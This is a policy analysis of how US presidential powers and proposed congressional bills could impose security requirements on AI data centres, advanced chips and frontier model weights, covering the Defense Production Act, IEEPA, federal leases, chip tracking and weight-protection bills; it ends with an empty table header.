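Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. To impose security rules on American data centres without waiting for Congress, a president would have to rely on existing statutes. Congress wrote none of the likely ones with AI data centres in mind, but some let officials demand information from companies, and others let them restrict dealings with foreigners. The government can also set its own terms when it leases out land or buys services.

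### Asking companies how they protect their models

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President direct American industry towards the needs of national defence. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555(a), the President may require reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Unlike export law, the power applies to companies in the United States that never deal with foreigners.

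President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use this power on AI. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting duty. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, a company would have had to notify the agency every quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The same duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits a second. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, that is:

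10^20 ÷ 989.4 trillion ≈ 101,000 H100s

BIS did not specify a bit length, and at the H100's 8-bit speed about 51,000 chips would reach the threshold. The Texas site's 67,000 H100s fall between the two figures, so its owner could have argued that the site was above or below the threshold. The developer renting the site would have had to report anyway if it planned a large enough training run.

After each notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions would have had to cover who owned and possessed the model's weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights and the training run. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. It expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on it.

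The proposal contained no security standard. A developer that truthfully reported keeping its weights on an office server would have complied. The proposal also didn't require developers to report a theft promptly, although BIS could have asked about past incidents. BIS planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for defence products and whether the government needed to do more. The penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a large developer, though the threat of prison might concern its executives.

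President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists it only as a proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to survey AI companies, but BIS still has general authority to run industrial surveys under the DPA and an older executive order, so it could send developers a new survey without asking Congress.

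That depends on Congress renewing the act. The DPA expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress didn't revive it until November. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended the act again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026.

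Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent sections of the act, and the information power is not among them. In early December, BIS could therefore still send a survey but might lose that power within days. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another short extension of expiring programmes as one of the likely outcomes. A House committee has also approved a broader revision of the DPA by 41 votes to 0, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The revision would widen the act's definition of national defence.

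One of the permanent sections, 50 U.S.C. 4558, gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements with the government for national defence. Developers could use it to agree on common security measures for model weights, but none would have to join.

### Could the President ration chips?

The DPA gives the president a much stronger power that nobody appears to have used for AI security. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511, the president may allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as national defence requires. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section to stop exports of scarce masks and gloves. On a broad reading, a president could allow dealers to sell advanced chips only to data centres that met a security standard.

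Congress requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot meet its defence needs in another way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips may well be scarce and critical, but the Pentagon can use another part of the same section to put its orders ahead of everyone else's. As long as that meets its needs, the second finding would be hard to justify.

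The allocation power is also a poor fit because Congress designed it to get supplies to those who need them for defence. Permanent rules on locks, guards and network monitoring have little to do with shortages. A president might defend a temporary allocation during a war or a severe chip shortage, but would have more trouble using the power to regulate every large data centre for years.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

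The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is better suited to the problem of remote access. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act lets the government investigate, regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The transaction can take place entirely inside the United States.

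In January 2021, Trump used IEEPA to order the Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for American cloud providers. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide their attacks. BIS proposed the rules in January 2024 and added a requirement from Biden's AI order.

Providers would have had to find out which customers were foreign or had foreign owners behind them, verify those customers' identities, and record names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks, and American providers would have had to stop dealing with resellers that did not. This could have helped in cases like Shenzhen University's purchase through an intermediary.

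The AI provision required a provider to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could also have restricted accounts held by particular foreigners, or by people in countries where such abuse was common. These rules would have covered servers in Virginia, but BIS's November 2026 remote access rule does not.

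The Commerce Department has apparently never finalised its proposal for identity checks and AI reporting. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks. The department could therefore still finalise those checks, probably after revising the proposal and collecting new comments.

Restricting ordinary AI training by Chinese companies would probably need a new emergency order under IEEPA. The 2021 order concerns malicious cyber activity, so it does not obviously cover a company that trains a shopping assistant in Virginia. A new order could also restrict the sale of a rack to a Chinese company's Virginia subsidiary, since the parent has at least an indirect interest in the purchase. That could close a gap in export law.

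Using IEEPA would not close the gap for buyers who look American. The Chinese money behind the purchases in the Hsu case might have given the government grounds to use it, but only if the sellers or officials had discovered where the money came from. IEEPA also gives the government no general power to make an American developer secure its model weights when every party to the developer's business is American.

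### Security terms for federal land

The government has the most freedom to set conditions when it owns the site. In Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction, and the data centres were meant to be operating by the end of 2027.

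In return, they would have had to follow standards for cybersecurity, physical security and supply chains, and cooperate with government assessments of the national security risks from their models. This was the closest domestic equivalent to the VEU programme. A company could get land and help with power and permits by accepting security terms, or refuse them and build elsewhere.

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any data centre opened under it. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, kept the use of federal land and focused on faster permits. It directed the Defense Department to consider the security of its bases when leasing land, but set no common standard for protecting the tenants' models.

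The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land at five bases in October. Security terms now depend on each department's solicitations and leases. An agency could still require guards, chip inventories or limits on outgoing data, because as the landlord it can put reasonable conditions in a lease without a new law.

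The government's leverage depends on how much companies want federal land. In a hypothetical case where the lease terms added $200 million to a project's cost, a developer might accept them if quicker access to power at the federal site saved $300 million, but would probably build on private land if it saved only $100 million. Leases could therefore create some very secure sites without raising the standard elsewhere.

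### Conditions on federal contracts

Government contracts offer similar leverage over more companies. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. The government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer reports thefts, vets the people who can copy the weights and lets an outside team test its defences.

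Such terms are easiest to defend when they protect something the government uses, such as a model whose weights the developer also keeps at a commercial site in Texas. The government has a much weaker reason to ask about security at that site if it buys only email from the developer.

The Biden administration tested the limits of this power in 2021, when it required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, arguing that this would make their work more efficient. At least three federal appeals courts ruled that the mandate probably exceeded the 1949 act. Another upheld it, but the government withdrew the mandate before the Supreme Court could rule. A security rule would be more closely connected to what the government buys, but a court might still object if the rule covered all of a contractor's commercial business.

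Section 1513 provides a clearer basis for AI security requirements in Pentagon contracts, because Congress specifically called for them. Neither law affects a company that does no federal work.

### Chinese equipment in American data centres

The Commerce Department can block or restrict the use of information and communications technology from foreign adversaries under Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in 2019 and is also based on IEEPA. This power applies only if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of a foreign adversary such as China or Russia, and the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. The department can also allow a transaction with conditions.

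This power also applies inside the United States. In June 2024 the department banned the American subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, from selling antivirus software in the country. In January 2025 it issued an industry-wide rule restricting Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars. A similar rule for data centres could ban Chinese-made management controllers, network equipment or control systems for power and cooling, even at a privately owned site with no federal customers.

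It would protect mainly against tampering by the supplier. An American operator could remove every Chinese component and still leave the weights unencrypted. The power also does not apply when an American dealer sells American chips to a Chinese-owned buyer, because it covers only technology from the adversary's side. If that buyer used the chips to offer a cloud service to Americans, however, the department could review the service.

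Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centres before a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a general rule on data centres since then. It could revive the planned restrictions at any time, and their cost would depend on how many components have suppliers outside China.

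### What the administration plans to do

The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for very high security mainly for the government's own work. Data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies should withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to write technical standards for these sites with industry. NIST's draft SP 800-239 is part of that effort. The plan also encourages agencies to use classified computing facilities.

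The plan proposes that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help commercial developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders. It also proposes a centre where companies and agencies can share information about threats. Its firmest demand on private infrastructure is that the energy and telecommunications systems behind American AI should be free of technology from foreign adversaries. Yet the administration has reportedly shelved its own equipment restrictions.

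The plan says that exports of complete packages of chips, models and software should meet US-approved security requirements, but it sets no such condition for the same packages at private sites in the United States. It also criticises Biden's AI order as the start of "an onerous regulatory regime", so this administration is unlikely to revive the 2024 reporting proposal, even though the law would permit it.

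#### Recommendations to individual agencies

IAPS recommends that several agencies use the powers and budgets they already have:

- NIST should write a security standard for AI data centres in stages, beginning with current good practice and ending with protection against the most capable states.
- The Defense Department should have its research agency, DARPA, hire two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and the other for physical supply chains.
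- The Department of Homeland Security should make sure that its coming rules on cyber incidents cover relevant AI data centres, or else set up a voluntary system for sharing intelligence. Federal contracts should also require incident reports.
- The Commerce Department should find out which data centre components come from China, then discourage their use through its powers over foreign-adversary technology and through export authorisations.

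The incident rules could make the biggest difference at a private site, because they do not depend on a federal contract. They are based on the 2022 cyber incident law, and their final text will determine whether operators must report a theft of weights to the government within 72 hours. They would not include guidance on preventing theft. The research posts would help with problems that no regulation can solve yet, such as signals leaking from chips. The suggestion to use export authorisations is somewhat less useful since BIS withdrew the VEU programme for data centres in November 2026, and it would in any case affect American sites only indirectly.

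#### Informal pressure

The administration also gets commitments from developers without citing a legal power to require them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement for government access to new models a "de facto" licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

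Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026), a news summary, reports that companies in the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. The accord has no legal force, although the summary calls the measures mandated. Developers may still comply to win government contracts, export approvals or goodwill. They could promise to protect model weights for the same reasons, but outsiders could not enforce those promises and another administration might not care about them.

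### Would the courts allow a broader reading?

An administration might try to use its survey, purchasing and emergency powers together to impose a general security code, but the courts would probably resist. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic and political importance. The Court relied on the doctrine in 2022, for example, when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

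Invoking national security does not guarantee that courts will read a law broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, although the act lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

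Checking the identity of foreign cloud customers is much easier to defend legally than the tariffs were, because IEEPA expressly allows the government to investigate and block foreigners' transactions and to require records of them. The DPA clearly allows the government to survey 15 large companies. The legal risk is higher if the government uses a survey law to order companies to install particular defences, or an emergency law to regulate business between Americans.

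#### Inspections

Even with a clear statutory power to inspect data centres, officials would probably need the owner's consent or a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner objected. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Data centres are unlikely to qualify while few security rules apply to them.

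This would slow inspections but not prevent them. A judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection based on a neutral plan, without evidence that the particular company has broken the law. An agency could also demand documents, as long as the company had a chance to object before facing a penalty. Surprise visits would be harder, which matters for chip diversion because an owner with advance notice might borrow machines or swap labels.

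#### Publishing code and weights

Developers could also invoke the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech. Another upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Courts have not yet settled how these decisions apply to model weights.

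The free-speech argument would be strongest against a rule that stopped a developer from publishing its weights. It would be weak against a rule that made the developer encrypt weights it wanted to keep secret, since that would not stop it from communicating anything. A company might also call a mandatory survey compelled speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other contentious material, but confidential factual answers about door locks and access logs are much less controversial.

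### Which threats could executive action cover?

The table assumes that Congress keeps the DPA in force and that the administration is willing to use these powers.

| Threat | Most useful existing powers | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security terms in federal contracts and leases; DPA surveys of other developers | Developers that take neither contracts nor land would have to answer questions but not improve their security |
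| Chip diversion | DPA surveys of chip holdings; IEEPA restrictions on foreign-owned buyers | Front companies that hide their foreign backers |
| Remote access by an adversary | Customer identification and restrictions under IEEPA | Customers who use convincing American identities |
| Sabotage | Bans on foreign-adversary equipment; terms in contracts and leases | Hackers, insiders and tampering with equipment from other suppliers |

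Executive action could do the most about remote access, because the customer is foreign and IEEPA gives the government clear power over foreigners' transactions. It could also make chip diversion harder, but the 2024 reporting threshold would have missed the known smugglers. The $160 million of chips in the Hsu case would be about 4,600 H100s at $35,000 each, less than a twentieth of the number needed to reach the threshold at 16-bit speed. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then have to survey many more companies.

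The Texas site would remain largely free to choose its own defences. The Commerce Department could make its owner identify foreign customers and remove Chinese equipment, and could ask the developer how it protects its weights. If the developer said that one technician could copy the whole model onto a drive, the department would have no clear power to make the developer require a second person's approval for such copying.

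## What new laws have been proposed for data centres, chips and model weights?

Only Congress can give the Commerce Department the power it lacks over the Texas developer. The clearest attempt so far is US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December. It would have required developers of the largest models to meet federal standards for protecting their weights, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. Most later bills would have the government test models, collect reports or write advice.

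A law must also specify whether it applies to those who own chips, run data centres, or make or hold models. That choice determines who pays for the protection and which threats the law doesn't cover.

### Duties that follow the chip

The chip bills closest to becoming law concern chips that go abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defence authorization act, whose final text had not yet appeared. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwells for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips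 sent abroad.

Judging by an earlier text, the Chip Security Act would require little of American sites. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding that text to the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a regular audit, a statement from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, or a location check over a network.

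The location check works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

Such a reply to a server in Houston would show that the chip was not in China, but not which building it was in.

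Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements "to any covered integrated circuit products in the United States". Even without that clause, a domestic sale would not trigger the tracking requirement.

Another, slightly broader provision lets Commerce keep a record of advanced chips, including those in the United States, with the location and current end user of each. But Commerce could demand information for the record only about chips going abroad. It could record what it already knew about other chips, but could not make their owners tell it more. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that the record is optional. The objection is sound, since an agency with a small budget may well choose not to keep one.

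The Chip Security Act would impose one duty on companies that need no export licence. Companies that produce, sell or transfer advanced chips would have to give the Commerce Department information on request, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the version a House committee approved in March. The office expects companies to already have this information. It also expects the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

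American buyers might end up with tracked chips anyway if NVIDIA put its location-tracking software on every chip. But Eastland reports that NVIDIA will require the software only for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A smuggler like Hsu could still avoid the software by claiming the chips were for an American site.

#### A registry of chips

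A registry of chips inside the United States would deal with Hsu's method more directly. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity when it left the factory. Every buyer would then report the chip's owner and location, and report again when reselling, moving or scrapping it. Researchers at IAPS proposed a chip registry in 2023 to counter smuggling, but none of the bills described here would create a domestic one.

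Yearly reports would be too slow, since one shipment in the Houston investigation reached a New York warehouse within a day. The registry would work better if the seller had to confirm the installation site before delivery and the buyer had to provide a message signed by the chips at that site soon after delivery.

Small operators may object to the paperwork. But if a report took an hour of an employee's time, at $100, it would cost less than 0.04 per cent of the price of one of the $281,000 servers in the Lui case. A university could afford that, but not round-the-clock guards and an elite red team for a room with four servers. A law could therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for physical protection.

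The harder objection is that BIS may not be able to run a registry well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Congress has not given BIS enough money to enforce existing export controls, and that its computer systems are outdated. A badly kept registry would miss smugglers and inconvenience everyone else. It would also show where American computing power is located, so foreign spies and saboteurs would want to steal it. However, most of the entries would come from a few very large companies that already keep inventories.

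#### Should chips be licensed like nuclear material?

American law already requires permission to possess some materials inside the country. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company generally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. Licence holders must measure what they have and report transfers to a national database. The strictest security rules begin at about five kilograms of highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. The commission also tests guards at the most sensitive sites with mock attacks.

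The case for licensing AI chips is much weaker than the case for licensing nuclear material, although inspectors can count both and a large quantity of either matters far more than a small one. Plutonium has few ordinary uses, whereas companies buy AI chips by the million to run chatbots and recommend films, and replace them every few years. Requiring a licence for every purchase would delay much harmless business, and counting chips would not protect model weights.

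#### Controls built into the chip

Ball, who later helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan, makes the best-known argument against using chips to police domestic AI. He argues that adding a processor to inspect the main processor's work for signs of misuse would create at least a government-mandated vulnerability in every advanced chip, and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing. He cites the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through wiretap systems that federal law required the companies to install. He also expects users to move to hardware without such controls, and other countries to put more effort into making their own chips.

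His argument is persuasive against chips that inspect what their owners compute, but weaker against a location check, which needs only a key and a clock and reveals nothing about the computation. Huizenga's text also says it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

But even a location check adds software that an attacker may be able to exploit, and it requires the chip to respond to a remote server. A site built to the SL5 draft would have no internet connection, so its chips could not respond. An on-site count of the chips would work better there.

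Ball does not object to security rules for data centres in principle. He calls it "eminently achievable" to offer large sites faster federal permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

### Duties that follow the building

The bill that Romney and other senators put to the US Congress in 2024 covered a "data center" capable of 10^20 operations a second. Unlike BIS's similar reporting proposal, it referred to the machines' "theoretical maximum" capacity, which suggests the faster 8-bit speed. On that reading, the Texas site is above the threshold, and the building's owner would have had to report only its location and the owner's name. The bill did not require walls, guards, vetted staff or a secure network at a data centre.

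The bill did require chip sellers and cloud providers to check their customers, and they would have had to record who really owned a customer and where it would use the product. But the duty applied only to dealings with foreign persons, and the bill counted any company organised under American law as a US person. Hsu's company in Houston would have been exempt from the checks, as would a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Virginia.

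A newer bill would collect much more information, for other reasons. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) would cover sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, according to King & Spalding. That could power about 16,700 H100 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Owners would report their water and electricity use, and the government would publish the figures. Knowing violations would carry penalties of up to $100,000 a day.

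S.5054 would give officials a list of sites that could hold large numbers of chips, but it imposes no security requirements. It might make sabotage slightly easier, because the disclosures include each site's backup power and stored fuel. Congress could keep those details out of the published disclosures without weakening the bill's environmental aims.

#### A seventeenth critical sector

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes federal minimum standards for the physical and cyber security of AI data centres. It also proposes making them the seventeenth sector of "critical infrastructure", alongside sectors such as energy and water. The think tank mainly worries that an attack on a data centre could interrupt government services, power grids or hospitals that depend on AI. It estimates that the country needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by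 2030.

Designation would give AI data centres a lead agency, which they now lack, but would not by itself require anyone to improve security. The current list of sectors comes from a presidential memorandum, which cannot give an agency power over private companies that Congress has not granted, so the proposed minimum standards would need a statute.

Standards for keeping services running would also differ from standards for keeping weights secret. A second copy of a model in another city lets a hospital keep using the model if the first data centre loses power, but it gives thieves another target.

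#### The chemical-plant model

Congress has regulated the security of private buildings before. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. A company that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to tell the department, which decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. Each of the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites had to write a security plan, including its perimeter, access, computer systems and staff checks. Inspectors checked each site against its plan.

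The department could judge whether a plan met the standard for its tier, but the law did not let it reject a plan only because a particular measure was missing. This approach would suit AI data centres, whose layouts vary and whose equipment changes quickly. A 20-megawatt site running customer-service chatbots could fall into the lowest tier, and one training a model with dangerous cyber abilities into the highest. The owner of the Texas building would have a duty of its own for the first time.

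However, Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, and the department lost its power to inspect the sites or enforce their plans. A security programme for data centres would need permanent authority, or companies might put off expensive work in the hope that the programme would lapse.

Offering companies permits in exchange for better security, as Ball suggests, would avoid a general mandate. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and address data centres' effect on electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm's summary mentions no security terms, but lawmakers could include them in the bill. The exchange would appeal only to companies that need a federal permit, and many data centres on private land get most of their permissions from local and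 state governments.

#### Would sites move abroad?

A domestic rule might push companies to build abroad, which already worries senators from both parties. In August 2025 Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds asked the Commerce and State Departments in a letter to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. Nextgov's *Senators call for robust security protocols over US-owned AI datacenters* describes the letter as seeking limits on which models may run in overseas and domestic data centres. But the passages it quotes ask for "strong, robust security requirements" only on overseas facilities, even though the senators evidently wanted the most valuable sites at home.

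Relocation became a more serious concern when BIS withdrew its standards for foreign data centres in November 2026. Holland & Knight note that the new licensing rules for Malaysia exempt certain American companies. An exempt developer could therefore install its chips there without meeting any general federal standard for the building. If a site in Texas had to meet an expensive standard, the developer would have a financial reason to build in Malaysia instead.

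But companies have other reasons to stay in the United States, including customers, staff, power contracts and the billions they have spent on American sites. Moving abroad also carries risks. Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, according to American Security Project. A law could also remove most of the incentive to leave by applying the same standard to an American developer's weights wherever the developer keeps them.

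### Duties that follow the model

Of the federal bills considered here, only Romney's would clearly have required private developers to protect their weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. The cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the NSA and NIST, would have written or chosen standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". Developers would have had to follow these standards and report how they did so. A new office in the Commerce Department could have set up ways to check that they had complied.

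The bill's definitions created two problems. First, they covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could argue that a nearly finished model was not yet accessible, although that is when a thief would gain most by stealing it. Second, they treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it a little further for a particular purpose, as a developer with the same duties. A five-person start-up that adapted a large open-weight model to read invoices might have had to meet the same standards as OpenAI.

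#### The pathogen model

The law on dangerous microbes is a better template for regulating model weights than the law on uranium, because microbes, like weights, can be copied. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds a listed pathogen such as anthrax. The FBI screens each person who will have access. The laboratory needs approval before it sends a sample to another laboratory, even one in the next town, and must report a theft or loss immediately.

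Under a similar law for weights, a developer would register each site that held a covered model, have its staff screened, and notify an agency or ask its permission before copying the model to another site, for example from Virginia to Texas. The SL5 standard expresses doubt that a private company could screen staff well alone, so government screening would help. Approval for each new site would be enough, and requiring it for every copy would be impractical because a training run may save one every hour.

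The list of pathogens changes slowly, but developers release new models every few weeks. An agency that had to name each covered model would soon fall behind, so a law on weights would need a general test for which models it covers.

#### Thresholds that go out of date

Congress does not yet have a good general test for which models a law should cover. Ball argues that any threshold based on a model's characteristics will become outdated. He expects the cost of any given ability to fall by about 90% in a year, so a threshold that covers only the leading models today will later cover ordinary ones from small companies. A threshold can also miss important models, as some did when developers found they could improve a model's reasoning with extra training after the main run.

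He would regulate leading companies instead of individual models. This would cover models that a company never releases, and a company's size changes more slowly than its products do. But a test based on the company could miss both a small firm with one very capable model and the cloud provider that stores the model.

Romney's bill told the Commerce Department to recommend changes to the definition every two years, but only Congress could have made them. Warner's newer Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061) defines covered models by how well they perform at tasks that pose serious risks. A board at NIST would write and update the tests. These tests come closer to measuring what makes weights worth stealing, but a developer might not know until late in training whether its model was covered. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring basic protection above a computing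 threshold and stronger protection once tests reveal a dangerous ability. It should also end these requirements for a model when open models catch up with it.

#### Open weights

Romney's bill contained no exception for open-weight models, although guarding copies of published weights achieves nothing. It also would have let the new office forbid the release of any model, open or closed, if the developer had not sufficiently reduced its biological, nuclear, cyber or similar risks. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

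A security law would meet less resistance if it didn't regulate whether developers publish their model weights. Ball thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier currently outweigh the added risks, but that this could change. A law could require developers to protect weights until they choose to publish them. Even a company that plans to publish its weights has a reason to stop someone from altering them before release.

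#### Advice and reports

Several bills address the security of model weights but would not require developers to protect them. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, introduced by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would have the NSA write guidance on protecting models from foreign theft and sabotage. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA would visit facilities, interview experts and recommend protections for weights. It would send Congress one report after 180 days and another a year later, with public versions. Developers would not have to follow the guidance, though it could become the basis for a binding standard.

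The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would similarly have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary security standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would evaluate how well developers' security protocols protect model weights. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents.

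The draft could reduce the protection of weights, because it would override state laws on the development of frontier models. If it overrode California's SB 53, voluntary standards would replace the requirement that developers publish and follow a plan for securing their weights.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in June 2026. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension would not secure the model's weights, which would stay on the developer's disks. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, which would let states set stricter rules for weights.

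Whether a theft of model weights would count as an incident depends on the definition. Congress could avoid California's mistake by requiring a report whenever a developer has good reason to think someone has copied its weights, even if nobody has been hurt. Reporting would be voluntary under Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would make it easier to report flaws in AI systems. Her AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024 would also have relied on voluntary reports.

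#### Giving the government a copy

Three bills would make developers submit their models for testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The department could ask for the weights. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

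Senator Warner's S.5061 would require a developer to give the NSA a covered model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before releasing the model. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the developer would not need the agency's approval and would not have to fix any problems the agency found. The minimum fine for withholding access is $100,000 a day, which would have little effect on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, or about $27 million a day.

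Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, unless the agency missed its deadline.

These reviews look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, but would not check whether the developer stores its weights securely. For weight security, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) proposes only an advisory committee to recommend best practices for securing models and laboratories.

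Handing over the weights also creates another copy to guard. Even the NSA, which is better at security than any AI developer, has lost valuable secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and attackers soon used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. An agency that held the weights of every leading American model, including unreleased ones, would be a very attractive target.

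Officials could avoid this danger by testing the model on a secured machine at the developer's own site, without making a second copy of the weights. If the NSA needed the weights on its own classified network, the law could limit the number of copies and require the agency to delete them after the test.

### Where the bills stand

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Crowell & Moring expects them to push for laws on AI safety, cybersecurity and data centres. President Trump, who prefers voluntary agreements, could veto any bills they pass.

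| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Main requirement | Regulator and sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
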